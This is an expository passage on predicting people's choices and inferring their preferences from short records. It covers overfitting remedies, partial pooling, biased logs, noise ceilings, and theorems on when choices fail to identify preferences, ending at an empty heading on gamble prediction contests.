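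Even a short record of choices can improve predictions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then from each of 13 more. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65% of the later choices with no information about the person, and 74% when given the person's 13 earlier choices. A simple utility model, with risk attitude and noise level fitted for each person, predicted 75%. The later pairs were close variants of the earlier ones, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

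### Perfect separation

Suppose the manager took the faster offer in all five recorded cases. If the proxy has a single weight $w$ for being faster, the total log loss on the record is $5\ln(1+e^{-w})$. This loss keeps falling as $w$ rises, so no finite weight minimizes it. The predicted probability of a fast choice is 0.88 at $w$ = 2, 0.993 at $w$ = 5 and 0.999 at $w$ = 7.

The first exception then produces a large log loss. If the proxy gave the slower offer a probability of 0.001 and the manager takes it, the loss is 6.9. A proxy that predicted 0.80 for the faster offer would lose only 1.6. This more cautious proxy loses more on every ordinary choice (0.22 against 0.001), but its total loss is lower unless the manager chooses the faster offer at least 24 times for each exception.

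Statisticians call such a record perfectly separated, meaning that some weighted sum of the features is positive whenever the person chose A and negative whenever they chose B. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) illustrates the problem with Bradley–Terry ratings for basketball teams. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so their best-fitting rating was minus infinity. Standard software reported −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. A naive test on those numbers finds no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. A supplier that the manager has never chosen would cause the same problem.

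Separation is common in short records. In simulations with no real effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) found it in 18% of datasets with 49 observations, 3.4% of those with 98, and none of those with 490. More features also make it more likely. If the manager decided twenty pairs by tossing a coin, a model with five features could fit all twenty choices perfectly about 1% of the time, one with ten features half of the time, and one with twenty features always. These figures follow from Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, which assumes that the features aren't specially aligned.

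### Penalising large weights

The most common remedy adds a penalty to the log loss $L$, so that training minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

Every update now also pulls each weight a little towards zero, and the weights settle where this pull balances the prediction errors. For the five fast choices, the weight settles at 1.18 when $\lambda$ = 1, which gives a prediction of 0.76. A weaker penalty of $\lambda$ = 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.94.

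The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight follows a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The negative logarithm of that distribution is $\lambda w^2/2$ plus a constant, so minimising the penalised loss finds the most probable weights given the prior and the record. With $\lambda$ = 1, the prior gives a probability of about 95% that the weight lies between −2 and 2, which means that the manager takes the faster offer between 12% and 88% of the time. A manager who always takes the faster offer must therefore do so 59 times in a row before the predicted probability of that choice reaches 0.95.

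Choosing $\lambda$ from the record can fail. The usual method tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts choices left out of the fit. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) found in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* that with separated data this method can select a penalty of zero, which brings back the infinite weights. In the manager's record, each left-out choice agrees with the other four, so the most extreme prediction scores best.

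Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty, based on the Jeffreys prior, that can work without tuning. They prove that it keeps all weights finite, provided no feature is redundant, and that it pulls predictions towards 0.50. With a single weight, it amounts to adding half a choice of each option to the record, so five fast choices out of five give a predicted probability of 5.5/6, or 0.92. This pull biases predictions when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes a correction that shifts the predictions until their average matches the observed rate, but this would not help with the manager's record, where the observed rate is 100%.

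### Stopping early

Training can also stop before the weights grow large. If the weight starts at zero, the step size is 0.1 and each step adds up all five errors, the prediction reaches about 0.76 after six or seven steps, 0.98 after 100 and 0.998 after 1,000. Stopping after seven steps therefore has much the same effect as the penalty with $\lambda$ = 1.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that this similarity is fairly general. The weights from the two methods differ in overall size by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The paper also analyses noisy choices with more features than records. If training never stops, the weights keep growing and the expected log loss on new choices becomes infinite. With the right stopping time, the predicted probabilities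 approach the true ones as records are added.

In the proof, the right stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows, so researchers set aside some choices as a validation set and monitor the loss on those. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for five passes through the data, then went back to the weights with the lowest validation loss. They had plenty of data, but researchers with only five choices to train a proxy on can hardly spare any for validation.

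Early stopping works worst for people whose preferences depend on something rare. Suppose one manager avoids any supplier with a recent safety violation, and this matters in 2 of 100 records. Those two records move the weight on violations far more slowly than the other 98 move the weights on price and speed, so training may end before the proxy learns this manager's one unusual preference.

### Pooling across people

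Other people's choices can provide a better prior than zero. Suppose a manager chose A in 4 of 5 cases. In the population, individual rates of choosing A average 0.50, and about two thirds of people have rates between 0.35 and 0.65. A Beta(5,5) distribution describes such a population, and combining it with the manager's record works like adding ten imaginary choices, five of each option:

$$\frac{4+5}{5+10} = 0.60$$

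The prediction is therefore 0.60 instead of 0.80. This method is called partial pooling because it compromises between using only the manager's own record and treating everyone as identical. The ten imaginary choices matter less as the record grows, and 40 choices of A out of 50 would give a prediction of 0.75.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the general formula, which for a single quantity is

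$$\text{estimate} = (1-B)\times\text{own average} + B\times\text{population average}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, $\tau^2$ the variance between people and $\sigma^2$ the noise in a single choice. In the example, $B$ is two thirds. The formula is equivalent to a penalty that pulls weights towards the population average instead of zero. If people differ greatly, $B$ is small. In the population that divides into two camps, a single choice shows which camp a manager belongs to, so pooling adds almost nothing. A prior can also come from psychological theory. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) began by training networks on simulated choices.

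The best-known example of partial pooling comes from baseball. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes predictions of 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season, based on their first 45 attempts. Pulling each player's average towards the group average of 0.265 cut the total squared error to less than a third. Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, started at 0.400. The method predicted 0.294 for the rest of the season, and he hit 0.346. Efron calls this the "Clemente problem", since the results of less talented players pulled his forecast down too far. But the forecast was 0.052 too low, while the unadjusted average was 0.054 too high. For Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, pooling halved the error.

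The prediction for a person with a very unusual preference can be further off than the one for Clemente. If someone chooses A 95% of the time, the average prediction under the Beta(5,5) prior stays below 0.90 until 80 choices are on record. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) attributes this problem to the usual method's pulling everyone toward the group by the same proportion, however strongly their own data conflict with the group's. A prior that leaves more room for exceptions reduces the pull when the conflict is strong. Suppose the proxy assumes that 90% of people come from the Beta(5,5) population and the other 10% could have any rate. The prediction after 4 choices of A out of 5 barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.61, but after 10 out of 10 it rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

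Liu and Zhang used data on real yogurt purchases to compare standard partial pooling with a network that had learned general patterns from millions of artificial datasets. The network predicted new purchases better, and its advantage was greatest for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. They attribute this to the standard method distorting the preferences of atypical shoppers. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, atypical people were also harder to predict. For participants who broke the consistency rules of standard utility theory, each additional violation, up to four, lowered the accuracy of predictions from their choices by 2.6 percentage points.

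### Bias that more records do not cure

Random noise averages out over a long record, but some errors remain however long the record is. One cause is that many logs include only the cases where someone acted. Suppose the manager sees 50 urgent and 50 routine pairs of offers, and would choose the faster offer in 90% of urgent cases and 50% of routine ones, or 70% overall. However, the manager orders in all the urgent cases but only 10 of the routine ones. The log then contains 60 orders, of which 45 + 5 = 50 are for the faster offer, or 83%. With more records of this kind, the estimate would become more precise but stay near 83% instead of the true 70%.

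If the log records which orders were urgent, the proxy can estimate the two rates separately and remove this bias. It still can't learn when the manager would rather buy nothing, because the log has no entries for lapsed offers. Liu and Zhang mention a related problem in sales data, where a product may be out of stock. A shopper who settled for a substitute looks the same in the records as one who preferred it.

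The people in the record may also differ from those whose choices the proxy must predict. Thomas and colleagues compared a laboratory dataset of choices between gambles with a larger dataset from online workers, covering more than 13,000 problems. A network trained on the laboratory data had an MSE of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on online ones. A network trained on the online data had an MSE of 0.0130 on new online problems and 0.0194 on laboratory ones, so the larger dataset didn't produce a proxy that worked for both groups.

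The difference between the groups depended on the problem. When one gamble was clearly better, online workers chose it less reliably than laboratory participants did. Thomas and colleagues reproduced much of this pattern by assuming that 27.6% of the online workers guessed and that the others chose like the laboratory participants but with more noise. These assumptions closed more than half of the gap in accuracy. Under their model, when 95% of laboratory participants choose a gamble, only 76% of online workers do, and when 55% of laboratory participants choose it, 52% of online workers do. Recruiting more online workers would make the estimate of 76% more precise but would not bring it closer to 95%. That estimate is right for a proxy meant to predict online workers, but biased for one meant to predict people who pay more attention.

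### How test scores mislead

A held-out test can hide all these problems if the test choices resemble the training choices too closely. If the manager reorders the same part every month and a random split puts some of those orders in each set, a proxy can score well by memorizing them. This is leakage, meaning that information about the test choices gets into training. Rescaling prices by their average over the whole log also causes leakage, though less obviously, because that average includes the test cases. Luo and colleagues therefore calculated such averages from the training data alone.

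Reusing a small test set can also give a misleading score. Suppose 20 proxies would each predict 70% of choices correctly in the long run, and someone compares them on the same 100 choices. The best of the 20 will score around 78% by luck. Bourgin and colleagues warn that repeated use gradually turns the public test sets of prediction contests into unofficial validation sets. They also scored one psychological model on 100 random samples of 210 problems each, and its error varied widely between samples. The error was much more stable with about 6,500 problems.

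The meaning of a good score depends on what the researchers kept out of training:

| Split | Kept out of training | Comparable use of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Individual choices, picked at random | The manager's next routine order |
| By problem | All choices on certain pairs of offers | A pair of offers that nobody has faced before |
| By person | All choices by certain people | A newly hired manager |
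| By task | All choices of a certain kind | Hiring staff, after training on purchases |

A proxy that stores how often people chose A for each pair of offers can do well when the training and test data are split by choice, but it can't predict choices for a new pair. Ellis and Huang tested new problems but not new kinds of problem. Luo and colleagues gave some of their networks a code for each participant and tested those networks on other games played by the same participants. Those scores don't apply to new participants, who have no code.

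### The noise ceiling and repeated choices

The noise ceiling, or best possible score, follows directly from the true choice rates. If the manager takes A with probability 0.70, no proxy can predict more than 70% of these choices correctly in the long run, or achieve an average Brier score below 0.21. Choice rates are less noisy, but they still vary when few people choose. With one independent choice from each of 16 people and a true rate of 0.5, the observed rate has a variance of

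$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{16} = 0.0156$$

If the true choice rate is 0.5, a perfect model would predict 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 0.0156. At a true rate of 0.9, its expected squared error would be 0.0056, so the lowest expected error a model can achieve depends on the problems in the test set.

These figures don't transfer directly to the online gamble data. An average of 16 people faced each problem there, but the rates average five choices per person. At a true rate of 0.5, the lowest expected error would be 0.0031 if all 80 choices were independent, and 0.0156 if each person repeated the same choice five times. The actual minimum is between these values, and finding it requires data on how consistently individuals choose.

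Test–retest consistency is how often people choose the same way when they face the same problem again. When *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated choices about which participants had been close to indifferent, participants chose the same option 70.8% of the time. *Ambiguity preferences for health* found 76% consistency in a similar test. Both tests deliberately used difficult choices, so people should be more consistent when one option is clearly better.

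A proxy can predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. If someone picks A with probability 0.82 each time, two independent choices agree only about 71% of the time, but a proxy that always predicts A is right 82% of the time. The same 71% could come from a mixture of choices that people always make the same way and choices they make at random, and then no proxy could do better than 71%. For choices like those in the 70.8% study, the ceiling on a proxy's accuracy is therefore between 71% and 82%. This assumes that people don't remember their first answer, because remembering it would make them look more consistent than they are.

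Consistency can also refer to differences between people. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on measures of risk preference. They estimated reliability, the share of the measured differences between people that is not random error, at 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between gambles and 0.61 for people's own ratings of their willingness to take risks. At a reliability of 0.25, the best estimate of a person's lasting attitude is only a quarter as far from the average as their measured score, which is partial pooling with $B$ = 0.75. Reliability can be low even when each person chooses fairly consistently, because if everyone has nearly the same attitude to risk, small slips account for most of the measured differences. The self-ratings are more reliable but aren't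 necessarily better predictors of choices, since the different types of measure agreed poorly with one another.

### Is noise only structure not yet found?

Some of the apparent noise in people's choices declines as they face the same problem repeatedly. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, showed 308 people the same 15 sets of gambles five times without feedback. By the last round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a consistent ranking of the gambles, nearly twice as many as in the first round. A proxy that tracks how often someone has faced a problem could therefore predict part of the variation. Allowing for ties, about a quarter of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions. About half of these showed at least one tie, so some of their choices were still arbitrary.

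When choices are not repeated, some researchers use the score of a very flexible model, such as a language model trained on many experiments, as an estimate of the noise ceiling. Luo and colleagues used neural networks in a similar way to test whether one kind of noise was really random. They combined data from 1,392 participants and about 1.27 million trials of a game with two slot machines. Each game starts with four trials in which the player must use a specified machine, followed by either one or six free choices. With six choices left, trying the less promising machine can pay off because the player can use what they learn. People explore more in these long games, and their first free choice is harder to predict. If it were harder to predict only because simple models miss complicated strategies, flexible networks should predict long-game choices about as well as short-game ones.

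A simple logistic model predicted 80.7% of first free choices in short games and 73.2% in long ones. Neural networks that weren't given the player's identity averaged 81.1% and 73.1%, so their flexibility alone gained almost nothing. Networks that were given it reached 81.9% and 75.9%, which still left a gap of six points between short and long games. The gap was already present in each participant's first game, and it remained when networks could use information from earlier games.

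The networks' predicted probabilities fitted the choices considerably better overall than the simple model's, so the networks did find structure that it missed. But none removed the difference between long and short games, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that exploration is substantially random. They acknowledge that the networks could only use what the experiments had recorded. Attention, boredom or the direction of a player's gaze might determine some of these choices, and their effects would look like chance in the data.

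A noise ceiling therefore depends on which circumstances were recorded. Luo and colleagues suggest measuring eye movements, pupil size and heart rate to see how much of the remaining variation becomes predictable.

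## What can be proved about inferring preferences from choices

A longer record reduces overfitting, but some questions about a person's preferences can't be answered however long the record is. Preferences are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one explanation. Choices often don't identify preferences, because people with different preferences can make the same choices. A proxy can then predict those choices perfectly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

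### What exact choice probabilities reveal

In the most favourable case, people follow the softmax rule exactly and the observer knows their true choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust show what the observer can then work out by turning the rule around:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(v_A - v_B)$$

If the manager takes offer A with probability 0.73, the left side is about 1. With $\beta$ = 1, values of −13 and −14 fit this, but so do 100 and 99, so the choices don't show whether the manager likes or dislikes both offers. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't even tell how large the difference is, because a difference of 2 with $\beta$ = 0.5 gives the same probability.

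Choices with later consequences are even more ambiguous. In the earlier example, a trial order with a new supplier leads to a discount next year, and the discount factor is 0.9. One manager finds the order a nuisance, worth −1, and values the discount at 2, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Another enjoys trying new suppliers, values the order itself at 0.8, and doesn't care about the discount. If placing no order is worth 0 and $\beta$ = 1, both managers place the trial order with probability 0.69. If the supplier then withdraws the discount, the probability drops to 0.27 for the first manager and stays at 0.69 for the second.

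Rawat and Rust give the general form of this ambiguity. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that situation $s'$ follows. For any choice of numbers $h(s)$, the rewards

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a) - h(s)$$

produce the same choice probabilities as the original ones. In the example, $h$ is 2 for the situation with the discount and 0 elsewhere.

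Counting the unknowns also shows that choices alone don't determine the rewards. With ten situations and two actions in each, there are 20 rewards to find but only ten independent choice probabilities. Economists often supply the other ten numbers by assuming the reward of one action in each situation, for instance that buying nothing is worth zero. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards still fit the choices perfectly but differ from the true ones. In Rawat and Rust's most extreme example, each reward equals the logarithm of the choice probability. These rewards reproduce any behaviour by describing a person for whom every future situation is worth the same.

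Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The observer must also know how the person turns preferences into choices. For example, a series of orders placed after the discount ended would distinguish the two managers above.

### When the person's rationality is also unknown

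In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that requirement in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treated behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, the possibly flawed process that turns rewards into choices. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

At least three odd explanations then fit any record. The manager might be perfectly rational and want exactly the choices in the log. The manager might be perfectly anti-rational, always picking the option they like least, and so want the opposite. Or the manager might have no preferences and follow the pattern mechanically. Nobody would believe any of these, and the obvious way to exclude them is to prefer simpler explanations.

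Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't be relied on to do this. They measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each odd explanation consists of the behaviour $\pi$ plus a short fixed instruction, such as "reward whatever this person does". Any other explanation, with planner $p$ and reward function $R$, contains enough information to compute the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Together, these facts give

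$$K(\text{odd explanation}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same for every person. The odd explanations are therefore always within a fixed distance of the simplest one. The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of the manager's choices are mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

The theorem shows that choosing the simplest explanation isn't guaranteed to find the believable one. It could still do so in a particular case, if the constants happened to make the believable explanation a little shorter than the odd ones, but nobody has a way to check that this happens for real people.

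Watching the person in more environments doesn't help by itself, because the odd explanations can fit the person's behaviour in all of them at once. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions that one group tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

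Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake. For example, an observer could assume that an order was a mistake if the manager regrets it the next morning. This seems reasonable, and people routinely interpret one another this way, but the inferred preferences then depend partly on an assumption that no record of choices can confirm.

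### A biased person who looks unbiased

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however absurd, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a very simple bias.

The setting is a multi-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. The options could be suppliers, with an on-time delivery as a success. The person has a belief about each supplier's on-time rate and updates it correctly after each delivery. To choose, the person draws one random value from each belief and takes the supplier with the highest draw. Under this method, called Thompson sampling, the person still occasionally orders from a supplier they are unsure about. The observer sees which supplier the person chooses but not how the deliveries turn out.

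The biased person misperceives some deliveries. An on-time delivery registers as on time with probability $u$, and a late one registers as on time with probability $v$. For a supplier with a true on-time rate of $\mu$, the person therefore registers on-time deliveries at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

In one of Biechy and colleagues' simulations, $u$ is 0.75, $v$ is 0.15, and the four options have true rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35. The biased person experiences them as 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. An unbiased person would make choices with exactly the same probabilities as the biased person if the true rates were the ones the biased person experiences.

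The proof goes through the choices one at a time. Both people start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of choosing any given supplier first. Whichever supplier they choose, both have the same chance of registering an on-time delivery, so their beliefs change in the same ways with the same probabilities. The same argument applies to every later choice.

So no method that uses only the choices can tell these two people apart better than guessing. Suppose a method labels the unbiased person "biased" with probability $q$. It must label the biased person "biased" with the same probability, so its error rates for the two people are $q$ and $1-q$. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or higher. A longer record makes no difference. In simulations, trained classifiers given up to 800 choices stayed at 50% accuracy.

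Such a bias can reverse the apparent ranking of the options. In another simulated case, $u$ is 0.30 and $v$ is 0.80, so a supplier that delivers on time 90% of the time seems 35% reliable to the person, and one that delivers on time 50% of the time seems 55% reliable. The person settles on the worse supplier, and the log looks just like that of an unbiased person who has found the better one.

The theorem compares people in two different worlds, so it depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. Purchasing logs usually include delivery dates, which would help a lot. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see the outcomes, it learned which person was biased.

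### Exposing a bias with forced failures

Confirmation bias is harder to mimic because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' version, successes always register, but a failure may register as a success, and this becomes more likely as the person's confidence in the option grows. If the person expects a success rate of $m$, then

$$P(\text{a failure registers as a failure}) \le C(1-m)^p, \qquad p>1$$

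where $C$ and $p$ set the strength of the bias. This can trap people in bad choices. In 1,824 of 4,000 simulated runs, the biased person got stuck with an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time.

An observer can use the same stubbornness to detect the bias, by making a trusted option fail several times in a row. Suppose the person's belief about an option is equivalent to five successes and one failure, which gives an expected success rate of 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person expects a rate of 5/22, or 0.23. A biased person who registered every failure as a success expects 21/22, or 0.95. If the person still picks the option next time, the observer concludes that the person is biased. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough forced failures bring the error of this test below any chosen level.

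In a simulation that started from this belief, 16 forced failures separated the choices of biased and unbiased people by 0.9, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The formula in the proof guaranteed that separation only after 260 failures. A gentler test, in which people choose freely and the option fails whenever they pick it, needed 27 rounds to reach it. This test exposed unbiased people to fewer forced failures, 9.6 on average compared with 16.1, because they soon gave up on the option.

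However, the simulated bias was extreme. With the values used, $C$ = 0.01 and $p$ = 2, a person who expects a success rate of 0.83 notices only about one failure in 3,600. Tests also worked on weaker biases, up to two orders of magnitude beyond the range that the proof covers, but biased and unbiased people make more similar choices as the bias weakens. The proof also requires that the person already trusts the option, chooses by Thompson sampling, and starts the test with the same beliefs whether biased or not.

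Forced failures can't detect every bias. If someone overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success ($v$ = 0), a forced failure looks the same to that person as to an unbiased one, so the test can't distinguish them. If $v$ is above 0, forced failures do create a difference between the two, but nobody has yet proved how large it is. It is also unknown whether choices could reveal confirmation bias without any intervention.

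Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that few real users would tolerate 16 failures in a row. They argue for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed link from preferences to choices and the real one. No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether a small mismatch leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences. Two theoretical papers appear to reach opposite conclusions on this.

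Hong and colleagues prove the more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the person's true preference parameters, such as the weight on speed, and $\tilde\theta$ the parameters that an observer infers with a wrong model. Then, under certain conditions,

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using the model's choice probabilities at the true parameters instead of the person's real choice probabilities. The constant $c$ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values.

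For example, suppose the manager takes the faster offer with probability 0.73, but the model predicts 0.70 when given the manager's true weight on speed. The divergence is 0.0022. If all choice probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, $c$ is 0.09, and the inferred weight can be wrong by at most 0.22. The observer picks the weight at which the model predicts 0.73, so the actual error is 0.15.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on human data. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer inferred the pad's position from their flying. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimates improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of the real players.

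*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares reward functions by how they rank possible ways of behaving, with a distance of 0 for the same ranking and 1 for the opposite one. It shows that if the observer's assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions will be below 0.5.

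We can adapt their argument to the trial order. Suppose people actually discount next year's value by a factor of 0.89, while the observer assumes 0.90. Anna gets 0.5 from placing the order and nothing later. Ben gets 89.5 from placing it and loses 100 next year. At the true discount factor, both totals are 0.5, so Anna and Ben behave identically. At 0.90, Anna's total is still 0.5 but Ben's is −0.5, so their reward functions favour opposite actions. Because their behaviour is identical, the observer has to draw the same conclusion about both, and that conclusion must be at least 0.5 away from the preferences of one of them.

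A small mistake about consequences can do the same. Suppose two people believe a supplier is punctual 80% of the time, but the observer assumes they believe 79%. The first person values any delivery at 0.5. The second values an on-time delivery at 20.5 and a late one at −79.5, which also averages 0.5 at 80% but −0.5 at 79%.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed choice probabilities can lead an observer to infer the wrong preferences. A person who takes A with probability 0.501 and one who takes it with probability 0.499 have opposite preferences, but an observer can easily confuse them. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't prevent this, since rewards can be large in ways that cancel out and leave behaviour unchanged. A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless by their measure, because it multiplies all differences in value by the same positive factor and so preserves the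 ranking.

Both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible preferences | A family in which exactly one member fits best | Any reward function, unless the observer can rule some out |
| Effect of preferences on choices | Moving away from the best fit worsens it at a minimum rate | Different preferences may produce the same choices, or nearly the same |
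| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in the ranking of ways of behaving |
| Scope | Average over the situations the person encounters | Worst case over all possible preferences |

The most important difference is the assumption that only one set of preferences fits best. This rules out pairs like Anna and Ben, who behave identically, and Skalse and Abate's theorem on discounting depends on such pairs. Ben's rewards are also rather strange, because two of them are huge and almost cancel. They must be even larger when the assumed discount factor is closer to the true one. If the assumed factor were 0.90 and the true one 0.899, Ben would have to lose 1,000 next year. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't excluded as well.

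Hong and colleagues' conditions can also fail in ordinary problems. They describe a small navigation task that violates their condition on the fit, because moving up is the best action when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As stated, the condition must also hold for every choice. A logistic rule with two weights fails this requirement because one pair of offers can't determine both weights. The proof would still work, however, if the condition held on average over the record.

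Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. For discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, two actions and rewards no larger than 1, the formula allows a divergence of up to 3.6, compared with 0.0022 in the example above. The theorem also does not account for sampling error, which is large in short records.

The optimistic result is probably the better guide for a purchasing proxy with a few weights and a varied record of offers. But its guarantee depends on choosing a suitable family of preferences, and a good fit to past choices doesn't prove that the family is right.

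### Which choices are most informative

A person who sometimes chooses the worse option can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. If the manager always took the better offer, the log would show which offers were better but not by how much, whereas softmax choices also show the size of the difference.

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that many systematic flaws can also be informative. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small random decision problems. An observer who knew the exact flaw tried to identify the person's reward function among 64 candidates. For seven of the eight kinds, the reward function was easier to identify at one or more strengths of the flaw than when the person was perfectly rational. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. In a driving example,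 a far-sighted driver stays in lane however much they value speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they value speed highly, so an observer can infer that preference from the attempt to overtake.

This benefit depends on knowing the flaw. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of flaw but not its strength was still better than assuming noise. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because real ones show a mixture of flaws, some of which nobody has described.

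Preferences are also hard to infer from people who are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn from the choices which option is best, but nothing more. If a manager always orders from the same supplier, no method can tell whether the manager considers the others worthless or just as good. Finding the best option is easy, however. When rewards are between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the learner's previous choice has a total shortfall at most 1 larger than the learner's.

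Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where the learner's choices settle into a softmax pattern and the observer knows $\beta$. The observer can then estimate differences in value from how often the learner chose each option. If the learner improves fast enough, the average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The bound is weaker when the learner rarely takes one of the options. They conjecture a similar guarantee for the predicted choice probabilities.

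A person's uncertainty about outcomes can help an observer infer their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell, 2021) shows this for yes/no decisions made without knowing the outcome. Suppose the manager can pay €150 for fast delivery to prevent a possible production stoppage. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a stoppage is greater than €150 divided by the cost of the stoppage. If the manager faces only probabilities of 1% and 99%, and pays only at 99%, the stoppage could cost anything from about €152 to €15,000. If the manager also faces probabilities of 10% and 20%, and pays at 20% but not at 10%, the cost must be between €750 and €1,500. The paper also gives conditions under which such decisions identify the exact trade-off even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

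A wrong assumption about which options were available can reverse the inferred preference. In the original log, the manager paid extra for speed in 14 of 20 cases. Suppose the slow offer had sold out in 10 of those 14. The manager then took the fast offer in only 4 of 10 real choices. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) that some kinds of these errors were harmless on average, while others led a robot to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

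### Predicting choices in familiar conditions

These impossibility results don't limit how well a proxy can predict choices under the conditions in its record, because they concern different explanations that predict the same choices. A proxy that models Biechy and colleagues' biased person as the unbiased one still assigns the right probability to each next choice. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the inferred reward function also exactly reproduces the observed behaviour when the observer runs it through the same wrong model used to infer it.

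The theorems don't help much in choosing a prediction method. Most assume that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities, so they don't show how many choices a proxy needs or whether a neural network would predict better than a simple formula.

The explanations can make different predictions once conditions change. The person who perceives a 90% reliable supplier as 35% reliable and a 50% reliable one as 55% reliable orders from the worse supplier. If that supplier starts making every delivery on time, the person will perceive it as only 30% reliable and come to prefer the other one. A proxy built on the assumption that the person judges suppliers without bias would predict even more loyalty to the improved supplier.

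Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions about new conditions are safe even when the preferences remain ambiguous. If the new supplier in the earlier example charged a fee for trial orders that lowered both managers' totals by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, both probabilities would drop from 0.69 to 0.57. An observer who can't tell the two managers apart can therefore predict the effect of the fee, but not the effect of withdrawing the discount.

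## Prediction contests on choices between gambles

A prediction contest scores models only on how well they predict choices, regardless of the preferences behind those choices. In the Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018, researchers submitted models that predicted how often people would choose one gamble over another. Some entries used psychological theory, some used machine learning, and some used both.

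### The gambles and the rules

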